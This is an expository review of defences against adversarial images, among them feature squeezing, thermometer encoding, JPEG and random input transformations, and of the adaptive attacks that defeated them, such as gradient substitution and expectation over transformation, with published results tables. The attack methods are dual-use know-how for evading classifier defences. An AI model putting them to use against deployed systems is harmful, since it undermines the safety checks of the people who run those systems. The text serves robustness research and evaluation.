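If any detector flags the image, D(x) is positive and the factor is greater than 1, so the extra label, N + 1, scores highest (provided the largest logit is positive, as it normally is). An ordinary attack on G that ends at any other wrong label has therefore fooled the classifier and all three detectors. The average L2 change needed was only 0.18, up from 0.11 on the undefended network.

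The usual argument for combining detectors assumes that they fail independently. If three such detectors each catch 80% of attacks, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. This calculation applies to a static attacker, who creates adversarial images without regard to the detectors. An adaptive attacker searches for adversarial images in that 0.8% and needs only one for each original image.

The detectors' misses were also correlated. Of the examples built to beat Gong's detector, 96% also beat Feinman's, as did 92% of those built to beat Metzen's. Adding Feinman's detector to either of the others would therefore catch few additional examples. In the other directions, only 18% to 51% of examples carried over, so the detectors did differ somewhat, but combining them still failed because the attack worked against all three at once.

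He and colleagues found much the same for a defence by Abbasi and Gagné, which combines a general classifier with specialists that each know only some of the labels. They minimised the summed loss of all the networks that could output the target label. On MNIST, every attack made all the relevant networks agree on a randomly chosen wrong label. The average change was 2.50, or 81% more than for a single network.

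### The reply from Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues answered in their NDSS paper, after obtaining the attack code from He's group. They accepted that an adaptive attacker can succeed but argued that feature squeezing makes the task much harder. The attack took about 20 seconds per MNIST image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. They tested only MNIST, because they had no version of the non-local means filter that would run inside the attack software.

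Xu and colleagues first pointed out that the published MNIST detector uses a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter than the 0.3076 of the early version. They set the attack to aim for the new threshold, left its other settings alone and added two targeted versions. The untargeted attack now succeeded on 68% of images, the version aimed at the next label on 44%, and the version aimed at the least likely label on 24%. They attributed the drop partly to the threshold and partly to the different network they used, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

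Second, they argued that these rates did not account for the size of the changes. In the successful examples, the most altered pixel had changed by 0.79 to 0.89 on average, almost from black to white, and some digits looked plainly tampered with. Because an attacker with no limit can always succeed, they clipped the finished examples so that no pixel changed by more than ε. At ε = 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of images and the targeted attacks on none.

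Third, they proposed making the detector unpredictable by drawing the cutoff for one-bit rounding from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. They tested this against the same attack, and then against one that accounted for three cutoffs (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) together. The last two columns are averages over ten runs.

| Attack goal | Fixed cutoff | Fixed cutoff, clipped to 0.3 | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs |
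|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 68% | 1% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next label | 44% | 0% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely label | 24% | 0% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

### How well the reply holds up

The clipping test measures the wrong thing, because clipping can itself undo the attack. Suppose the attack raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.8. The pixel rounds to white, so the change appears in both the unrounded image and the rounded copy. Clipping the change to 0.3 leaves the pixel at 0.3, which rounds to black, so the change disappears from the rounded copy. The network then tends to classify that copy correctly, and the attack fails. The examples had average maximum changes of 0.79 or more, so clipping at 0.3 was bound to undo most of them.

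An attacker who had to stay within 0.3 would not make that change. They would use projected gradient descent or a similar method, returning every pixel to the permitted range after each step, and would rely on the grey pixels that a change of 0.3 can push across the cutoff. The original attack minimises L2 distance and does not limit the change to any single pixel, so its examples do not show what a search within the limit would find. The 1% is therefore a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker limited to 0.3.

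The true figure may still be low on MNIST, where few pixels are grey, but colour photographs lack that protection. The CIFAR-10 detector rounds to 5 bits, which puts the levels 0.032 apart, so every pixel value is within about 0.016 of a rounding threshold. The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is enough to move any pixel value to a neighbouring level.

The stricter threshold also applies only to MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the published detector accepts any score up to 1.1402, because its squeezers disturb clean photographs so much. The examples that He and colleagues made for that dataset averaged 0.168, far below that threshold. However, those examples faced a simpler detector, without non-local means and with coarser rounding, so they do not prove that the published one would have accepted them.

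Randomising the cutoff works mainly against an attack that leaves pixels just past it. A pixel at 0.52 turns white with a cutoff of 0.50 and black with one of 0.55. An attacker can get around this by moving pixels further, without knowing which cutoff the detector will draw. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 covers about 89% of the draws, and three cutoffs were enough to recover most of the lost success. When the target was the least likely label, the new attack succeeded more often against the random detector (28.5%) than the original attack had against the fixed one (24%). The random detector was harder to fool, so the original attack must have been missing examples that a better search could find.

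The improved attack succeeded, but the average L2 change in the untargeted examples rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and Xu and colleagues describe many of the images as unrecognisable. Using three cutoffs is a small-scale version of an attack that optimises the average result over many random draws.

### Beating the published detector with stronger ordinary attacks

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, took a simpler approach and strengthened existing attacks without adding a term for the detector. They used the same networks, joint detectors and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, and attacked 100 test images from each dataset.

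The first was the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, whose confidence setting, κ, is the margin by which the logit for the wrong label must exceed every other logit. The second was EAD, a variant that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes and so tends to concentrate its changes in fewer pixels. They started both at κ = 10, the value in the original feature squeezing experiments, and increased it. The third was BIM, run for ten steps, for which they raised the L∞ budget instead.

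These are the CIFAR-10 results. An attack succeeds if the network misclassifies the image as intended and the joint detector accepts it. The last column covers only successful untargeted examples.

| Attack | κ | Any wrong label | Next label | Least likely label | Average L∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.033 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 0.073 |
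| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 0.130 |
| EAD | 10 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 0.079 |
| EAD | 30 | 78% | 51% | 23% | 0.146 |
| EAD | 50 | 94% | 96% | 90% | 0.206 |
| BIM | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.070 |

At κ = 70 the first two attacks succeeded every time, whatever the goal. Sharma and Chen write that EAD did better than Carlini–Wagner in all cases, but in their CIFAR-10 figures it is slightly behind at κ = 50. EAD's advantage is at low κ.

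In their original evaluation, Xu and colleagues used only targeted versions of Carlini–Wagner and detected nearly all of them, which agrees with the two zeros in the first row. An untargeted version with the same κ gets past the detector about a third of the time, with an average L∞ change close to the usual budget of 8/255.

A result by Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, helps to explain why κ has such a strong effect. They proved that an operation on the image can change the network's label only if

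margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

Here the margin is the gap between the two highest logits before the operation, and Δ is the vector of changes the operation makes to the logits. The label can change only if a rival logit's change exceeds the top logit's change by at least the margin. Two entries of Δ can differ by at most √2 times the Euclidean length of Δ.

κ sets the minimum for that margin. If smoothing shifted the logits by a Euclidean length of 15, an invented figure, it could reduce the margin by at most 21.2. An attack with κ = 10 might then lose its wrong label, while one with κ = 30 would keep a margin of at least 8.8. With ten labels, margins of at least 8.8 before and after smoothing keep the L1 score below 0.0028, low enough to avoid detection even at the MNIST threshold. The network already gives the wrong label a probability above 99.9% at κ = 10, so a larger margin barely changes the output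 until a squeezer is applied.

On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 40 succeeded on 87% of images when any wrong label counted, 97% when the target was the next label and 100% when it was the least likely label. EAD succeeded on 97%, 100% and 100%. The reply's supposedly adaptive attack had succeeded on only 68%, 44% and 24% against the same threshold, so much of the shortfall is due to its settings, which date from the looser threshold.

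The objection about the size of the changes still applies to these MNIST results. At κ = 40, the average L∞ change was above 0.8 for every attack goal. BIM needed 0.9 to reach 100% success on untargeted attacks, and Sharma and Chen concede that its MNIST images are clearly distorted. On CIFAR-10, BIM needed an average change of 0.07, about 18 on the 0-to-255 scale, to produce any wrong label, and 0.30 to produce a chosen one. Sharma and Chen judge the CIFAR-10 changes minimal by eye, but most are well over the usual budget. The later test by Aldahdooh and colleagues is stronger evidence that feature squeezing fails at that budget.

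### Later attacks and newer detectors

An attacker can also make large changes to an image instead of small ones. Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, altered CIFAR-10 images with five photo filters modelled on Instagram's, which adjust contrast, saturation and brightness. An evolutionary algorithm chose the order and strength of the filters by querying the classifier and the detector, without using gradients. It was designed to both raise the share of changed labels and lower the share of detected images.

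Baia and colleagues tuned a single sequence of filters on 200 images and applied it unchanged to 9,800 others. Depending on the version of the algorithm, the sequence changed the label of 56% to 64% of them, and feature squeezing detected only 3.4% to 4.5% of those. A shift in colour affects neighbouring pixels alike, so a median filter has little to remove. The detection rates make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because they were measured with a threshold of 1.7547, looser than the published 1.1402. The changes are also visible by design and have no L∞ or L2 limit.

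More recent papers tend to treat the weakness as known. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) calls feature squeezing one of the best-established detectors of its type but adds that attackers can get round it. Newer detectors based on the same idea have the same weakness. Kalita and Singh tested one that applies six mild changes to an image, including a small rotation, blur and JPEG compression, and measures how stable the prediction is. Against projected gradient descent with perturbations of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, its area under the ROC curve was 0.83. The network's confidence alone scored 0.37, worse than chance, because attacked images tended to get more confident predictions than clean ones. An attacker who penalised unstable predictions could evade the detector, but far fewer of the attacks then succeeded. This supports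 Xu and colleagues' claim that a consistency check makes the attacker's task harder.

A detector can do better if it is trained against attackers who know about it. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to recover the correct label from attacked images. Each attacked image used in training came from a search that pushed the classifier towards a wrong label and the verifier away from the right one. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label, with the threshold set for about 5% false positives.

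They then attacked both networks together, using 1,000 successful targeted examples for each test. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, about 57% of the examples got past the verifier on CIFAR-10, and between 51% and 57% did on two other datasets. Types of attack that were not used to train the verifier did no better than the type that was, as long as they used the same L∞ limit. With an L2 attack, about 96% of the examples got through on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10, another set of photographs. The L2 limit of 3.0 was large for CIFAR-10, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74.

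## Thermometer encoding and attacks that replace the missing gradient

Feature squeezing leaves the classifier unchanged and checks its answers. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (ICLR 2018) instead changed the form in which the classifier receives each pixel, and trained it on that form. The design follows from co-author Ian Goodfellow's earlier argument that networks are too linear, so that tiny changes to thousands of pixel values add up.

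### Turning one pixel value into ten

A thermometer code compares a pixel value x with a row of evenly spaced thresholds. With l levels, entry k of the code is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, because the value exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not the four from 0.7 to 1.0. A brighter pixel has more ones, like a rising column of mercury. A one-hot code, the more common way to feed categories to a network, has a single 1 that marks the interval containing the value, which for 0.66 is the seventh of ten.

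| Pixel value | Rounded down to a tenth | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0100000000 | 1000000000 |
| 0.66 | 0.6 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |
| 0.69 | 0.6 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |
| 0.72 | 0.7 | 0000000100 | 1111111000 |

One-hot and thermometer codes both discard the difference between 0.66 and 0.69, as rounding does. Any two different one-hot codes differ in exactly two entries, so the code for 0.66 is as far from the code for 0.72 as from the code for 0.12. Thermometer codes preserve the order of the levels, because the code for 0.66 differs from the code for 0.72 in one entry and from the code for 0.12 in five. With ten levels, either code expands a CIFAR-10 picture from 3,072 numbers to 30,720.

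### Why more numbers might help

The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w. The pixel's contribution, w·x, is a straight line as a function of x, so increasing x by ε always adds w·ε. Rounding the pixel turns the line into a staircase with the same average slope.

A thermometer code gives every threshold its own weight. The pixel's contribution is the sum of the weights of the thresholds below x, so it can rise or fall in any pattern as x increases. Suppose the first three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.9. A pixel value of 0.15 contributes 0.5, 0.25 contributes 0.8, and 0.35 contributes −0.1. If all the weights are equal, the contribution is proportional to the rounded pixel value, so input quantisation is a special case of the thermometer code. Buckman and colleagues report evidence that networks trained on these codes learn less linear boundaries between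 labels.

That freedom doesn't guarantee robustness. With ten levels, a shift of 0.031 in the right direction moves about 56% of evenly spread pixel values across a threshold, and each crossing flips an entry from 0 to 1 or back. Whether the flips matter depends on the network's learned weights, and therefore on how it was trained.

### An attack on the discrete code

Projected gradient descent cannot make small changes to an entry that must be either 0 or 1. Buckman and colleagues therefore built an attack for discrete codes, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). For each pixel, the attack scores every level the pixel can reach within the budget, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and feeds the network the weighted average of the levels' codes. This average varies smoothly with the scores, so the attack can follow a gradient. As it runs, it gradually concentrates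 almost all the weight on one level. The Gumbel-Softmax attack that He and colleagues tried on feature squeezing works in a similar way but adds random draws.

At an L∞ budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a network with thermometer encoding and ordinary training kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA. Accuracy rose to 79.16% when Buckman and colleagues added adversarial training on examples generated with seven steps of LS-PGA. They reported that the best earlier result under a strong white-box attack was 50.00%. On MNIST, the improvement over the best earlier result was smaller, from 93.20% to 94.30%.

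So thermometer encoding was tested against an attacker who knew about the encoding, unlike feature squeezing in Xu and colleagues' main experiments. The weakness was in the attack, which was adaptive in design but bad at finding adversarial examples.

### A warning in the test results

Athalye and colleagues noticed that one of the paper's own results pointed to the problem. Buckman and colleagues had also tested the thermometer network on adversarial examples built using an adversarially trained network without the encoding. These examples lowered the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which had full access to that network, lowered it only to about 80%.

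The gap was one of the signs of gradient masking described earlier. It also meant that 80% was too high to report. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails. By that rule, the network's robust accuracy was at most 67%, even before anyone designed a better attack.

Athalye and colleagues list one more sign that an attack is probably stuck, which is that a much larger permitted change doesn't give a much higher success rate. They warn that these signs may not cover every case.

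The warning also applies to automated versions of the checks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a robustness testing kit, compares white-box with black-box attacks before the main tests and sets a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between them. If this discrepancy is a difference in accuracy, the thermometer network would have passed, because its gap was about 13 percentage points.

### Substituting a gradient

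Athalye and colleagues' answer was gradient substitution, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the real encoder and h a differentiable function that roughly resembles it. Starting from the original picture, or a random point near it, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. Encode the current picture with the real encoder, z = g(xₜ), and compute the network's loss on z.
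2. Compute v, the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The network itself is differentiable, so this gradient is exact.
3. Carry v back to the pixels through the stand-in, by multiplying it by the derivative of h at xₜ. Call the result u.
4. Update the picture as in projected gradient descent: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(u) ).
5. Encode the new picture with g, and stop if the network gets it wrong.

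The attacker uses the stand-in only in step 3. If the attacker also used it in step 1, the attack would optimise against a different network from the real one, and its examples might not fool the real one. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both steps made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against another defence.

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps than it would on an undefended network. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps across their experiments. They do not count the extra time as a benefit of the defence, because a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but succeeds as often. The same objection applies to Xu and colleagues' point that the adaptive attack on feature squeezing took about 60 times as long as an ordinary one.

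### When the identity function is enough

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, h(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. It works when the defence returns a picture of the same size with nearly the same values, g(x) ≈ x, as rounding to a moderate bit depth and JPEG compression do. Athalye and colleagues used the identity for both. With this stand-in, step 3 has no effect, and the attacker computes the undefended network's gradient at the processed picture.

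The earlier example of a pixel value of 0.35 rounded to 3 bits illustrates one step of the attack. Suppose the step size is 2/255, or about 0.0078, and the gradient of the loss at the rounded picture is +0.4 for this pixel (an invented value).

- The real rounding gives 0.35 × 7 = 2.45, which rounds to 2, so the network receives 2/7.
- The true derivative of rounding is 0. The pixel's gradient is 0.4 × 0 = 0, and an ordinary attack leaves the pixel where it is.
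- With the identity as stand-in, the gradient is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Its sign is +1, and the pixel moves to 0.3578.
- The real rounding now gives 0.3578 × 7 = 2.505, which rounds to 3, so the network receives 3/7.

A step of 0.0078 has changed the network's input by 0.143, about 18 times as much. The attack computes the next gradient at the new rounded picture, so that gradient reflects the jump, and the attack can reverse the jump if it overshot. The earlier attack on rounding by He and colleagues lacked this feedback because it computed gradients at the unrounded picture.

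The identity is a poor approximation for individual pixels. It predicts the same small effect at 0.30 and 0.35, but a pixel at 0.30 cannot reach a threshold even after four steps, and the effect at 0.35 is much larger than predicted. Over a whole picture the errors tend to cancel, because the staircase rises as fast on average as the straight line. Also, under an L∞ limit, moving a pixel without crossing a threshold does not reduce how far the attacker can move other pixels, because each pixel has its own limit. Under an L2 limit it would, because all the pixels share one limit.

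The approximation is less accurate for one-bit rounding, which turns a pixel value of 0.55 into 1. A steep S-shaped curve may be a better substitute in this case.

### A stand-in for the thermometer code

The identity cannot replace a thermometer encoder, which takes in one number and returns ten or more. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp:

h(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

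For a pixel value of 0.66 and ten levels, the real code and the stand-in compare as follows.

| Threshold | Real code | Stand-in | Slope of stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Each of the four from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper states that rounding the stand-in down recovers the code. That would give ten zeros here. Rounding up gives the right answer, so "floor" is presumably a slip for "ceiling".)

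The pixel's gradient is the sum of the network's gradients for the first six entries, which is a crude guide. A pixel at 0.68 has the same code, and increasing it by 0.031 would switch on its seventh entry, but the attack ignores that entry's gradient because the slope there is 0. The attack also counts the gradients for the first five entries, even though no change within the budget can switch them off. It still works because it needs a direction that is useful on average and has many steps to correct mistakes.

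### Accuracy before and after

All the figures in this table are for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

| Network | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Ordinary pixels, adversarial training | – | 47% |

The last network has no encoder, so Athalye and colleagues attacked it with ordinary gradients. They report its accuracy under attack as 47% in their results summary and 50% in a graph. With ordinary training, the thermometer network's accuracy had already fallen to 1% at half the budget, no better than that of a network without the encoding.

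The middle row is the more damaging result, because the combined defence did worse than adversarial training by itself. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is any change within the budget. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so an attack has to approximate it. LS-PGA found changes with a loss well below the maximum, and the network learned to resist those changes. Athalye and colleagues blame the drop to 30% on this weak training attack. The experiment therefore condemns the encoding together with its training method, and leaves open how a thermometer network would do if it trained against gradient substitution. Even so, the encoding would have to beat 47% to be worth adding.

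### Other defences that masked their gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined thermometer encoding and eight other defences from the same conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on making gradients unusable to attackers. The attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits on image changes that the defences' designers had chosen. For defences that randomly alter the image, the attackers averaged gradients over many random draws. The two defences whose claims survived were both forms of adversarial training.

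PixelDefend, another of the seven, uses a generative model to replace an image with a similar but more typical one. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. It argued that an end-to-end attack would be too difficult because gradients vanish over the model's many repeated computations. An attack using gradient substitution skipped those computations in the backward pass and cut accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

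Masked gradients remained a problem after 2018. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) tested a defence whose randomness and combined predictions severely masked its gradients. Adaptive attacks at 8/255 lowered its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These figures come from a corrected version of the evaluation, because a bug in the first version had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Attacks need checking as carefully as defences, starting with whether the altered images stay within the limit.

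### What adversarial training achieves now

Any defence based on rounding has to compete with adversarial training, which has improved a great deal since 2018. The usual source for comparisons is *RobustBench*, a public ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses only queries, and accepts lower accuracy figures found with other attacks. The best entries from its tables, which include models up to 2024, are below. The figure for Mądry and colleagues' method comes from an early edition.

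| Dataset and L∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best CIFAR-10 model is a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists in first place. It still fails on more than a quarter of test pictures. The ImageNet result is notable because Athalye and colleagues had listed the difficulty of adversarial training at that scale among the method's main limitations. They also pointed out that training against L∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured by other distances, and these figures don't measure that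 protection.

Some published figures are somewhat higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet for models that use MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values. Croce and colleagues list the same models at 73.10% and 58.92%. They aim to record the best-known attack on each model, so their lower figures are safer to rely on. All six MeanSparse models in their tables rank below the best model of the same architecture without MeanSparse. Suppressing small variations inside a network may therefore have the same problem as suppressing them in its input.

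A classifier that rounds its inputs would not normally qualify for the ranking, because Croce and colleagues exclude defences whose gradients are generally zero. They also exclude defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop. All three kinds often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. A designer who wants to compare a rounding defence with the ranked models has to supply the adaptive attack, and a weak attack would make the defence look more robust than it is.

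Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and the table understates this loss because the best robust models are much larger than the ordinary ones beside them. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points over 96 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and 8.5 points over 30 ImageNet models at 4/255. Rounding CIFAR-10 pictures to 4 bits lowered the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' network by less than two points, which helps to explain why lightweight input processing remained attractive after these attacks.

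## Compression, filtering and random transformations before the classifier

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared five ways of transforming an image before classification. The tests used ImageNet and ResNet-50, a standard network that labels about 76% of clean images correctly. Three of the methods already existed: cropping, rounding to 3 bits and JPEG compression. The paper proposed the other two, total variance minimisation and image quilting, as defences.

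### Five ways to rewrite a picture

To defend by cropping, the defender takes 30 random 90×90-pixel squares from a 224×224 picture, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. Cropping and enlarging move and rescale the attacker's changes but don't remove them. Rounding to 3 bits works as in the earlier examples.

Total variance minimisation throws away a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the picture from the rest. It looks for the picture z that minimises

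‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here x is the incoming picture and M is a mask with 1 for each value kept and 0 for each value dropped, so the first term measures how far z departs from the kept values. TV(z) is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ (0.03 in these experiments) sets the weight given to smoothness. A row of pixels with the values 0.20, 0.23, 0.20 and 0.23 has a total variation of 0.09, which flattening the row to 0.215 reduces to zero. A row with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6, the same as a gradual ramp from 0.2 to 0.8. The method therefore tends to flatten small ripples, while blurring a sharp edge into a ramp would not lower the total variation.

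Image quilting replaces each 5×5 patch of the picture with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from clean ImageNet pictures. It uses either the closest match or a random choice from the ten closest, then cuts the overlapping patches along lines that hide the seams. The classifier receives only pixels that the attacker never touched, but the attacker can still fool it by influencing which patches are selected.

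### JPEG's rounding step

Guo and colleagues took JPEG compression from a 2016 study by Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy. JPEG is a form of input quantisation too, but it rounds wave patterns instead of pixel values. The encoder separates brightness from colour, cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of a step size s:

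c′ = s · round( c / s )

The step sizes are larger for fine patterns, which people notice less. At quality 75, which Guo and colleagues used, the usual brightness table has a step of 8 for the flat tone and 50 for the finest pattern.

Suppose the finest pattern in a block has a strength of 4 and a quantisation step of 50. If an attacker raises the strength to 16, the change disappears, because 4/50 and 16/50 both round to 0. If the attacker raises it to 34 instead, 34/50 rounds to 1 and the decoder restores a strength of 50. JPEG then enlarges the attacker's change from 30 to 50, just as pixel rounding can enlarge a change near a threshold. An attacker who knows about the compression can also put the changes into coarse patterns. A step of 8 for the flat tone is only one level of average brightness on the 0-to-255 scale, so JPEG leaves such changes almost intact.

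The rounding blocks gradients in the same way as bit-depth reduction. In 2017 Richard Shin and Dawn Song got round this with a differentiable version of JPEG that replaces round(c) with

round(c) + (c − round(c))³

where c now stands for the strength after division by the step. The slope of this curve is 3(c − round(c))². It is 0 at a whole number and rises to 0.75 at the threshold halfway between two. The attack therefore concentrates on patterns that are close to switching levels, whereas the identity function, the simplest stand-in, treats all patterns alike. Christoph Reich and colleagues published a closer approximation of real JPEG in 2024, which also gives gradients for the quality setting and the table of step sizes.

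### A grey-box attacker who has never heard of the defence

Guo and colleagues tested the transformations against a "grey-box" attacker, who has the network's architecture and parameters but is "unaware of the defense strategy that is being used". In this report's terms, this is a static attacker with full access to the classifier. The attacks were FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner. They ran Carlini–Wagner with a confidence setting of κ = 0, lower than the κ = 10 used against feature squeezing. To strengthen it, they multiplied the finished perturbation by a constant, but they did not search for an example that would survive the transformations.

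They measured budgets by normalised L2 distance, which is the size of the change divided by the size of the picture, ‖x − x′‖₂ / ‖x‖₂. If a picture's values, on a 0-to-1 scale, have a root mean square of about 0.5, a normalised distance of 0.06 means a typical change of 0.03 per value, or about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

When an ordinary network classified the transformed images, cropping worked best, keeping accuracy at 40–60%. Total variance minimisation and quilting kept it at 30–40%. Guo and colleagues suspected that cropping had an unfair advantage because ResNet-50 had already seen cropped images in training, so they retrained the network on images transformed by each of the other methods.

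Retraining helped a great deal when the attacker built examples on the original network and the defender used the retrained one. Quilting then withstood 80–90% of attacks. Combining cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting with a different network, Inception-v4, kept accuracy near 71% against all four attacks, compared with 75% on clean images.

Rounding and JPEG did badly when the attacker also had the retrained network and lacked only the transformation in front of it, and Guo and colleagues call both "weak defenses" in this setting. The other three transformations did better. The following accuracies are for a normalised distance of 0.06, and the last row is for a network with no transformation, trained on one-step adversarial examples built against several other networks.

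| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

The attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network in the last row but only half of each system in the other rows, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The results are therefore not directly comparable, although the transformations did far better than adversarial training against every attack except FGSM, the one that network had trained on. In the row for total variance minimisation, a single-step attack also did more damage than a ten-step one, which was one of the warning signs in the thermometer case.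 Here it probably means that the ten-step attack was fitted too closely to a network without the transformation.

Guo and colleagues attributed the difference between weak and strong transformations to two properties. A good transformation should be hard to differentiate, and it should be random, so that the attacker has to find one change that works for many possible pictures. Rounding and JPEG have only the first property. By the same reasoning, they saw adversarial training as having a disadvantage, because the trained network stays differentiable and so remains open to gradient attacks. I think this is the wrong way to judge it if the aim is to know how robust a network is, because measuring robustness requires a usable gradient.

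### Averaging over randomness

Randomness does defeat a careless attack. If the defence draws a new mask or a new crop each time, the gradient from one draw describes a picture that the classifier will never see again. The remedy is to attack the expected result over all the draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for a picture x within the budget that maximises

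E[ L(θ, t(x), y) ], with t drawn from T

where T is the defence's distribution of transformations, t is one draw, and L, θ and y are the loss, the parameters and the correct label as before. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k draws:

∇ₓ E[ L(θ, t(x), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(θ, tᵢ(x), y)

Suppose that five draws of the random transformation give gradients of +0.6, −0.3, +0.5, −0.2 and +0.4 for one pixel. Their average is +0.2, so the attacker should increase the pixel's value. Using only the second draw, the attacker would have decreased it. The attacker needs to know the distribution of transformations, but not which one the defender will draw.

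An attack often needs only a few random draws per step. Athalye and colleagues used ten against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The defence's original evaluation had used only a single gradient step.

Xie and colleagues proposed another defence, which resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, allowing about 12,500 different patterns. They attacked a small fixed set of these patterns, measured an accuracy of 32.8% and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. But an attacker can sample new patterns at each step instead of going through them all. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was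 wrong ten times out of ten.

Against the transformations that Guo and colleagues tested, the attack depended on what stood in the way of the gradient:

| Transformation | Obstacle | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Randomness | Averaging over draws |
| Rounding to 3 bits, JPEG | No useful derivative | Gradient substitution with the identity |
| Total variance minimisation, quilting | Both | Averaging and gradient substitution together |

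Against total variance minimisation, the attacker draws several random masks at each step of the combined attack and rebuilds the picture once for each mask. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at each rebuilt picture, averages these gradients, and applies the average directly to the original pixels, without differentiating the reconstruction.

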